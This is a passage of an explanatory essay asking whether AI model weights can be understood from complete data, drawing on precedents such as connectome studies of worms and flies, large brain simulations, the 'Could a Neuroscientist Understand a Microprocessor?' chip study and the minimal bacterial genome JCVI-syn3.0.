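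Atkinson next tried the method on networks that recognised two kinds of object. The method's top two guesses included at least one of them 28.8% of the time, but both only 1.4%. That is far better than chance, but poor for such a small change in the task. A decompiler doesn't have this problem, since it relies on the meaning of each instruction and can handle programs unlike any its makers had seen.

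Scaling up to language models would be harder still. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* points out that Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights but accepts only 131,072 tokens of input, so at one token per weight it could take in 0.0016% of a model its own size. A more basic obstacle is that a meta-model learns to explain other models by training on examples with correct explanations, and nobody has those for large trained models. iter.ca suggests training models to follow a known flow chart and teaching the meta-model to recover the chart. Researchers have already trained networks to recover RASP programs from the weights that Tracr produces. Both methods rely on a known program for the correct answers, so a meta-model that does well on them might still fail on a model that learned from ordinary text.

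### How far the software precedent goes

In these experiments, the models recovered a complete program only from networks that a language model had written, and those programs matched exactly. They recovered only partial information from trained networks: the layout of a game, a split between two groups of outputs, an induction head, and a sign that something was wrong with a model. The success of software reverse engineering is therefore a good reason to expect full recovery when someone has compiled a program into the weights, but a much weaker reason to expect it for a large language model.

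Where the weights came from may explain only part of the difference. Astra's Breakout network was also tiny and sparse, with units that acted as switches, and any of these would make a network easier to read. Training can produce sparse networks too. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with few nonzero weights, and people could follow the circuits in them even though the transformers weren't built from a program. If sparsity matters most, the lack of source code is less of an obstacle than it appears.

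Researchers could find out by training an ordinary dense network to copy every move of Astra's Breakout network, then asking the same models to decompile the copy. The researchers would know that a short program for its behaviour exists. If the models recovered that program, or another that matched it in every state, the main difficulty with trained networks would be their size and the lack of a simple program for most of what they do. If the models failed, training itself would be making it hard to recover a program that they could otherwise read.

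## Wiring diagrams of nervous systems

Nervous systems are in one way a closer precedent for trained networks than compiled software is, because nobody wrote a program for them. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of a few small animals. Such a map, called a connectome, lists the animal's neurons and the synapses through which they signal one another. To make one, researchers cut the nervous system into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and follow every fibre from picture to picture.

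At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that makes the next neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly between the two cells. The photographs show where synapses are and how many join each pair of neurons. They don't directly show how strong a synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits, though researchers can sometimes infer the latter from the substance the first neuron releases.

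A connectome also contains little information about how each neuron responds to its input. Some neurons fire steadily and others in bursts, depending on the ion channels in their membranes. Neurons can also act on cells with which they share no synapse, by releasing substances such as neuropeptides that spread through the tissue, and a microscope shows no connection between these cells.

### The worm with 302 neurons

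In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner looked for an animal small and simple enough to map completely, and chose the worm *C. elegans*. According to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, his group printed electron micrographs of the worm on paper and traced fibres through thousands of images with coloured pens. One aim of the work was to learn how a nervous system creates behaviour. John White and three colleagues published the result in 1986. It was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal's nervous system, as Emmons (2015) notes in *The beginning of connectomics*.

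From the start, the map helped researchers find the neurons behind particular behaviours. A worm, for example, speeds forwards when touched lightly on the tail and backs away when touched on the head. Researchers used the map to choose neurons likely to control these responses, killed them one at a time with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. By 2013, this and similar work had linked more than 60% of the worm's neuron types to at least one behaviour.

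That year the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder pointed out that researchers still didn't know what most of the connections did. Early guesses about how signals would flow through the worm had been largely wrong. The sensory neurons for tail touch form 31 synapses with 11 kinds of neuron, but only one of those kinds is essential to the response, and it accounts for 4 of the synapses. For head touch, the essential connection accounts for 2 of 58 synapses.

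Bargmann and Marder argued that one wiring diagram allows many behaviours, and that factors outside the diagram select among them. For example, one type of sensory neuron in the worm detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions encourage the worm to gather with others. The diagram includes both sets of connections, so no one can predict from it alone which way the worm will go. A neuropeptide receptor can silence the gap-junction route and leave the chemical synapses working.

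Chemicals called neuromodulators can alter every neuron and every synapse in a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Some synapses that are visible under a microscope have no effect until the right neuromodulator arrives.

### Measuring the worm's signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton later tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its signals (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They engineered worms in which purple light activates a chosen neuron and every neuron's fluorescence changes with its activity. They held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the rest. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

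Activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%. The test was strict, and the results for many of the other pairs were inconclusive. But a separate test classified a large share of the pairs directly wired together in the connectome as having no functional connection.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the researchers simulated the whole network. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and used gene activity to estimate which synapses excite and which inhibit. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the predictions had an R² (the fraction of variance explained) below zero, meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

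In case the connection strengths and signs were wrong, Randi and colleagues adjusted them to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding connections, but the agreement was still poor. They then tested mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and similar substances. The wiring predicted these worms' signals somewhat better, as one would expect if normal worms rely partly on signals that bypass the wiring. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely without synapses.

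The engineered worms were much less active than ordinary ones, and some of the simulation's timing assumptions may be wrong, so the wiring may not fully explain the mismatch between the simulation and the measurements. But the measured signals also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the connectome did, which suggests that missing data was a large part of the problem.

### One rhythm from many circuits

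Even if biologists could measure every synapse and ion channel in one animal, they might not know the values in the next. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a rhythm that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

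Later models of the same rhythm gave similar results. A 2026 study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, collected model circuits whose cells fire in the same order with similar timing, but 7 of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* compared 100 such models and found that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels. If real circuits behave like this, a connectome leaves out the properties to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

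These circuits match only in the rhythm that the researchers measured, and they might respond differently to a change in temperature. The nine-number network and its disguised version, by contrast, give the same output for every input.

It is risky for biologists to combine measurements from several animals into one circuit, because the animals' wiring may differ. A developer has every weight of the model being studied and doesn't need to combine measurements from different models, though findings about one model may not carry over to another.

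### A whole fly brain with one free number

Connectomes have been considerably more useful for prediction in the fruit fly than in the worm. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It also included the predicted main neurotransmitter for most neurons, which gives a good idea of whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

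In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned this map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When another neuron fires, it pushes this voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the effect then fades. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The researchers took every value from the connectome or earlier studies except the effect of a single synapse, which they chose themselves. With their value, a single firing of one neuron would make a resting neuron fire only if at least about 160 excitatory synapses connected the two.

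A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Predicting "no" for every type would have been right about 92, but would have missed all 14 types that make the fly lift its proboscis.

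Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. Without this experiment, which included many easy negatives, the figure was 84%. Some predictions were surprising, such as those about a group of taste neurons that earlier work suggested attracts flies to weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

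Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In a living brain, one neuron can activate another by inhibiting a third that was suppressing it, which is probably why the simulation missed a cell type called Phantom. It also failed on a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides. The team expects poor results wherever neuropeptides are important, and cites the worm atlas as evidence.

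The fly predictions were mostly about whether a neuron would respond or whether it mattered to a behaviour, in two well-studied circuits with known sensory neurons and outputs. The worm simulation had the harder task of predicting the size of the response in every pair of neurons, which explains some of the difference in success.

### Training the missing values

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 simulated neurons, wired according to the connectome of the part of a fly's visual system that detects motion. The network has 1.5 million connections, but its neurons belong to only 64 types that repeat across the eye, so the connectome left only 734 numbers unknown. These described how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse between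 each pair of types. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips.

The training used no recordings of neural activity, so the trained network's predictions could be compared with 26 earlier experiments. The median prediction across a group of trained models was correct for all 32 tested cell types on whether the cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models also identified the cells that first detect the direction of motion. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got most of the light responses right but did poorly on direction. Models trained without the detailed wiring also did poorly.

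The wiring and the task do not fully determine how each cell in a model responds, a limit of the method that Prinz and colleagues' work would lead one to expect. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. In some models they did too, in others they responded to downward motion, and in others they had no preferred direction. The models whose T4c cells correctly preferred upward motion had the lowest average error, at 5.297, but those whose cells preferred downward motion averaged 5.316, less than half a percent higher.

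A recording from T4c would be enough to reject the wrong models. Keeping only the models that matched it also corrected the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that provide input to T4c.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings are needed to make up for not knowing the properties of individual neurons. They used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the same unit properties. They trained the student to match a few of the teacher's units, then checked its predictions for the others. A small number of recordings gave predictions well above chance, but a student without the teacher's wiring failed to predict the other units.

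The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimensionality of the activity rather than the number of units. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns in the activity. If 1,000 neurons all follow different mixtures of two rhythms, the dimensionality is two. Larger brains might therefore not need many more recordings, provided that their activity is low-dimensional.

### A fly's body and a worm's brain

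In September 2026, researchers published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It includes about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons* (2026). The nerve cord contains the motor neurons for the legs, so a complete map makes it easier to study how the brain controls the body.

Two months later, a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a model that connects a fly's wiring diagram to a simulated body. According to 许 (2026) in the Chinese news article *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of touch-sensing bristles to neurons as well. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those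 neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

Realistic walking alone would have been poor evidence that the model works as a fly does. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless because worms have no legs and the training could make up for the wrong wiring. The comparison with activity in living flies makes the Janelia model more convincing.

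### When no data are missing

Much of what biologists have to estimate or leave out is available to the developer of an AI model:

| Information | Connectome | Weights and code of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Nearly complete | Complete |
| Strength of each connection | Estimated from the number of synapses | Exact |
| Excitation or inhibition | Often estimated | Exact, as the sign of the weight |
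| How each unit responds to its input | Mostly missing | Exact |
| Signals that bypass the connections | Missing | None exist |

Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much connection strengths matter for reconstructing a network. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, tried to reconstruct each one from partial information, and compared the activity of the reconstruction's units with the original's. When they knew only which units were connected, the typical correlation was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections but 0.38 for networks with 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case.

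Biologists had the worm's wiring but lacked much of the other information that determines what a nervous system does, so the worm's history is weak evidence that AI models will stay opaque. The success with the fly is also less encouraging than it seems. It consisted mainly of predicting which neurons would respond to a stimulus, and a developer can get the equivalent information about an AI model, with no error, by running the model.

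Even with complete data, researchers still have to find out which parts matter for a behaviour, and testing them one at a time isn't enough. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for minimal circuits in simulations based on connectomes, notes that parts with little effect individually can be necessary together, and that the same problem arises in finding circuits in artificial networks. The network that averaged the adding and subtracting circuits is a simple example, since it fails only when both circuits are removed. The 253 million hidden units in Kimi K3's experts form 32 million billion pairs. Testing a million pairs per second would take about 1,000 years, and some behaviours may depend on larger groups.

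Researchers also have to describe what they find in a form that people can follow. Bargmann and Marder expected this, rather than collecting the data, to be the hardest part of understanding large circuits, because people are bad at thinking about many interacting nonlinear processes at once.

The simulated visual system is an artificial network, so researchers had access to all its parameters, and they could explain how T4c detects upward motion. Light at a point on one side of the cell's field of view excites the cell quickly, while light at a point on the other side inhibits it after a delay. An edge moving upwards reaches the exciting side first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards reaches the inhibiting side first, and the delay makes the inhibition coincide with the excitation and cancel much of it.

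This explanation was much easier to find because the researchers knew what the circuit was for and which part of the visual field each neuron served, and because they could study 64 cell types instead of 45,669 separate neurons. A language model also reuses its weights, applying the same ones at every token, but Kimi K3 still has hundreds of millions of different hidden units. Nobody has a list of types to sort them into, and the model performs far more tasks than detecting motion. Features and single-neuron descriptions are attempts to create such a list, which biologists could often start by looking at the shapes of cells.

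## Simulating a brain or a chip without explaining it

Anyone who has a network's weights can simulate it perfectly by running it. Neuroscientists have spent two decades trying to do something similar for brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation if it produces the right outputs by the same internal steps as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A copy of an AI model does this exactly. An exact copy isn't enough for understanding, or developers would have understood their models from the first day. But people can also experiment on a copy, and attempts to simulate brains give some idea of how much they can learn that way.

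### A small piece of rat cortex

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by Henry Markram, published a digital reconstruction of a small piece of the cortex that handles touch in a two-week-old rat. It contained 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes, according to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. Nobody had a wiring diagram for this tissue, so an algorithm found the places where one neuron's output fibre met another's input branches, then used laboratory measurements, such as the typical number of synapses between two connected neurons, to select which of these contacts became synapses. The reconstruction had 37 million synapses, and its simulated activity matched findings from tissue in a dish and from living animals, according to *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*.

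In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger successor with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Researchers imitated the flick of a whisker in a part of this model with about 210,000 neurons by activating simulated fibres from the thalamus, which relays touch signals. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports that the cells in each layer then fired much as they do in a living animal.

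The European Union's Human Brain Project had the far more ambitious aim of understanding the human brain by modelling it in a computer. It began in 2013 with a budget of €1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it had involved about 500 scientists and cost some €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023. It did not produce a working model of a human brain. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) lists other results, including a brain-inspired computer and models of individual patients' brains that help surgeons compare possible operations. The project also created EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and software. Outside experts concluded that the project had significantly advanced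 neuroscience, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. That may well be true, but most of these achievements are tools and don't amount to the understanding the project sought.

### A mouse's cortex and an "uploaded" fly

In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The Allen Institute's press release, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, said scientists could use the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages the brain. But Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model's connections can't change with experience, and that it lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.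 He also warned that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The simulation is an advance in computing, but its medical uses depend on better models and much more data.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems made a bolder claim, that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its video shows a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system, which joins Shiu and colleagues' brain simulation to Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model. What the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used only a handful of them, set by hand how strongly each affects movement, and used separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, to move the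 legs. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that this is "not a full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

In September 2026, people began posting videos in which the new connectome of a male fly seemed to play video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how the systems behind them worked. The creator of the Beat Saber video said that the system had been trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of its visual input. In some other projects, a flexible artificial network trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behaviour. As with the worm brain that made a fly's body walk, lifelike behaviour was poor evidence that the simulated brain was accurate.

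### Bonini's paradox

A perfectly accurate simulation of a brain might be as hard to understand as the brain itself, a problem known as Bonini's paradox. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, uses the paradox to argue that a good explanation has to leave things out. In the same way, someone can reproduce the nine-number network's behaviour perfectly by copying its numbers, without learning why it behaves that way. The explanation is that one unit counts the ones and the other cancels the count when there are two. This leaves out nearly all of the numbers, and it is also true of the disguised version, in which most of them are different.

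Miłkowski argues that modellers can't know which details to leave out until they decide what they want to explain, and he thought that Blue Brain had no clear target. Biologists weren't sure that the column of cortex it modelled has a function of its own. He compares the column to an arbitrary length of the digestive tract, which an anatomist could mark out even if it had no distinct function. A reviewer of the digital sphinx paper by Tuthill and his colleagues is harsher, calling Blue Brain a failed project and saying others should learn from it that more detail may not bring more insight.

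The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith complained in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014) that the largest models didn't see, move or think in any interesting way, which made them hard to compare with most of what is known about the brain. He started from behaviour when designing his own model, Spaun. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) describes the model, which has 2.5 million neurons, each much simpler than Blue Brain's. Spaun receives images and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can switch between eight tasks, such as copying a handwritten digit, recalling a list and working out a rule. For example, after seeing 0074 become 74 and 0024 become 24, it can work out what 0014 should become.

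Spaun's builders can explain how it does this because they chose a function for each group of neurons, such as switching between tasks for a group that represents the basal ganglia. They based these choices on what they thought the matching brain regions do, but Miłkowski notes that no data existed to test directly whether the brain has the same overall organisation. Spaun's clear explanation may therefore be wrong about the brain. Blue Brain is closer to the biology but leaves most of what it simulates unexplained.

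### Experiments that tissue doesn't allow

Defenders of detailed simulations can reply that a simulation is useful for doing experiments, even if it isn't an explanation in itself. A 2013 Blue Brain experiment concerned local field potentials, the combined electrical signals that an electrode picks up from many neurons. Researchers had usually assumed that these signals come mainly from currents at synapses and the passive currents that balance them. Nobody can measure both the currents in thousands of neurons in living tissue and the signal they produce, so researchers calculated both from a simulation. They found that the main source was active currents, which a neuron's own ion channels produce.

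Researchers can also change things in a simulation that are fixed in an animal. The whisker-flick study compared two versions of the cortex model with different wiring, which would be impossible in a living rat. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), all members of the Human Brain Project, argue that the project's main goal was to build general-purpose simulators rather than to model particular brain areas, so that scientists could run many candidate models, including ones nobody had thought of yet.

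This reply is strong, and even stronger for AI, because an experiment on a copy of an AI model gives the right answer about the original, while one on a simulated rat may be wrong about real rats. However, the researchers who studied field potentials had a specific question and knew which measurements would answer it. Experiments are much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

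### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors were connected. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the original games.

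Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts it needs, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard analyses would lead towards this description. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal.

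Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, and any one of 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". If only one of the games used a certain instruction before its first picture, for example, damage to the parts that carry out that instruction would stop only that game.

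The other analyses also found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip works:

| Analysis | What it found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores information and one that controls access to the registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it carries out instructions |
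| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that switch much more at certain brightnesses | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness, and probably just vary with the stage of the game |
| Looking for coordination among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Brains give similar results, although the chip's parts interact in a much simpler way |
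| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps predict another's future activity (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which stores results | It also found a false link within the decoder and, in one game, missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
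| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The researchers recognised them by comparison with 25 signals they already knew, and the patterns reveal little about the processing |

The brightness result suggests that labeling an artificial neuron by what activates it can mislead, because a neuron can respond reliably to something that has nothing to do with its function. Likewise, a linear probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it.

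### Objections to the chip study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that many of their methods are old and that newer ones might do better. Some of their tests were also crude. After damaging a transistor, they checked only whether a picture appeared. Checking which numbers in the registers were wrong would help show what the transistor does. Anthropic's researchers used a more specific test when they replaced "spider" with "ant" in a model's activations, because they could predict the new answer.

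Games are also a poor choice of behaviour because each one uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the chip had only been adding, the transistors whose damage changed the answers would have given a rough outline of the adder. Jonas and Kording agree that this would have been more informative, but point out that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain. AI researchers, however, can train a network to do only clock arithmetic, or give a large model a single sum.

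The most serious objection is that a chip isn't much like a brain. A small team designed the 6502 from one kind of part, and the chip carries out its instructions without randomness. A brain evolved, has hundreds of types of neuron and can often work around damage. Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to think their methods would work better on brains. They are probably right about the chip's small size and lack of noise. But if many neurons in a region have similar functions, averaging their activity could be more informative in a brain than in a chip, where neighbouring transistors may have unrelated functions.

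Researchers can get complete data on an artificial network, as they can on the chip, but nobody designed the network's algorithm, as with a brain. A method's performance on the chip is therefore only a rough guide to how well it would work on a network.

The study is still good evidence that complete data and a standard set of analyses aren't enough to understand a system. People do understand this chip, so the study doesn't show that understanding is impossible. But they rely on knowing about binary numbers, registers and adders, none of which are labelled in the data. Jonas and Kording say that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage with the 113-hour clock, because they could recognise the trigonometry in the network's weights. Nobody yet knows what to search for when explaining most of what a large language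 model does.

Jonas and Kording suggest that neuroscientists try new methods on a processor first, where they can check the answers. Interpretability researchers can do the same with networks whose algorithm they already know, such as those Tracr compiles. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a large model, although one that succeeds may still fail on trained weights.

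## Sequenced genomes and genes of unknown function

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a very long sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. People can store a genome on a computer, copy it exactly and edit it, as they can with a network's weights. When President Bill Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Scientists declared the sequence of about three billion letters essentially finished in 2003.

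Sequencing the human genome soon answered some basic questions. Humans have only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, which make up about 2% of the genome (Budowle, 2013, *ENCODE and its first impractical application*). But progress against common illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes has been much slower than Clinton's speech suggested, partly because reading the DNA letters isn't enough to know what they do.

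### What the letters leave out

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA. For most genes, the RNA carries the instructions for a protein. Biologists worked out the code for these instructions in the 1960s. Each group of three letters, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. For example, ATG GCT AAA means methionine, alanine, lysine.

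The genetic code depends on the cell. TGA marks the end of a protein in most organisms, but in the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* it stands for the amino acid tryptophan, so the same gene could produce a whole protein in one cell and a fragment in another.

It is much harder to work out what a protein is for. AI systems such as AlphaFold can now often predict the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into, but proteins with similar shapes can have different functions. The cell also has to make the protein at the right time. A liver cell and a nerve cell have nearly identical genomes but use different genes, partly because of stretches of DNA called enhancers, which help switch genes on and can be hundreds of thousands of letters away from them.

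If either of two genes can do an essential job, the cell survives when one is deleted but dies when both are. The network that averaged the adding and subtracting circuits had the same kind of backup. Whether a gene is needed also depends on the environment. For example, a bacterium that lives on glucose doesn't need genes that digest other sugars.

### A bacterium with 473 genes

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted a cell so simple that they could find out what every gene does. In 2010 they built a nearly exact copy of the *M. mycoides* genome, with 901 genes, and put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and multiplied with the new genome. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they reduced that genome.

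The researchers first used published research and some early experiments to choose 440 genes that looked unnecessary. They then built the reduced genome in eight segments and tested each one in combination with the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly. The team concluded that nobody knew enough to design a minimal genome from first principles.

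In a larger experiment, the team next took a short piece of DNA that usually disables any gene it lands in, inserted it at random places in the genome, and collected about 80,000 colonies of altered cells. If a gene had no insertions in any surviving colony, the cell probably couldn't live without it. The team also let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations to see which insertions slowed growth. They classed 240 genes as essential, 432 as unnecessary and 229 as in between. Their first design had failed because it left out too many of the genes in between.

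In the second design, each of the eight new segments worked when the rest of the genome was original, but the eight together didn't produce a living cell. The main cause was pairs of genes that could substitute for each other, with one gene missing from one segment and its partner missing from another. The team identified 26 genes to consider restoring, and two more rounds of design led to JCVI-syn3.0. Its genome has 473 genes and 531,000 letters, which makes it smaller than that of any cell known to reproduce independently in nature. The cell divides about every three hours, compared with every hour for the 901-gene version.

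Hutchison and colleagues had built this genome themselves and could delete any gene in it, but they didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes were for. They knew the general type of 84 of these, for example that a gene's protein carried something across the cell's membrane, but not what it carried. They knew nothing useful about the other 65. Nearly all of the 473 genes, including most of the unknown ones, are necessary for the cell to survive or grow well.

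### Ten years of work on the unknown genes

Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommended looking for the functions of such genes as an engineer would, by starting from what a cell needs. Biologists have since found likely functions for several dozen of the genes. Some of these functions, such as disposing of damaged proteins and toxic by-products, were missing from the first analysis.

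Another way to find a gene's function is to look for similar genes in other species. In 2016, 79 of the 149 genes didn't fit even a broad category, such as metabolism or transport. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019) assigned 31 more proteins to categories, mostly as transporters, and left 48 uncategorized.

Researchers can also restore deleted genes and see what changes. JCVI-syn3.0 grows into odd shapes, including long filaments. In *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021) added back 19 genes to make a strain called JCVI-syn3A, which looks normal. Seven of the 19 were enough to restore a nearly normal shape, but the researchers knew the role of only two of those seven. Although they had full access to the cell's genome, one of the researchers, Elizabeth Strychalski, said "Life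 is still a black box" in an announcement by NIST (2021), the US standards agency.

The most recent attempt is by Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They began with 56 proteins that still had no informative description after Danchin and Fang's work. They compared the proteins' amino acid sequences with those of known families. They also compared the shapes AlphaFold predicted for the proteins with measured shapes of other proteins. This produced leads for 16 of the 56. One probably carries a sugar, or perhaps a building block of DNA, into the cell. The cell has genes for processing certain sugars, but nobody had identified how those sugars get in.

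Resemblance can be misleading. One of the essential genes encodes a protein that resembles a bacterial toxin called DarT, but all four amino acids that DarT needs to work are different. The cell appears to depend on this broken version of the toxin, which presumably has some other function. Other genes may only seem essential, because inserting DNA into them also disrupts a neighbouring gene. Mushegian and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to determine what these proteins do.

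It is hard to say exactly how many of the 149 genes biologists have explained, because many of the new answers are predictions and some give only a category. In *Toward the Complete Functional Characterization of a Minimal Bacterial Proteome* (2022), Bianchi, Pelletier and colleagues counted about 90 of the 452 protein-coding genes in JCVI-syn3A as unannotated. Mushegian and colleagues put the number of genes in JCVI-syn3.0 without a predicted function at 50–60 before their own work. Even in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, almost 20% of the essential genes have unknown functions, according to *Essentialome-Wide Multigenerational Imaging Reveals Mechanistic Origins of Cell Growth Laws* (2025).

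Researchers have simulated the cell despite these gaps. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, modelled the whole cycle of about 100 minutes in which JCVI-syn3A grows and divides. They used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated one grows, so they didn't have to derive everything from the genes.

### Is 80% of the human genome functional?

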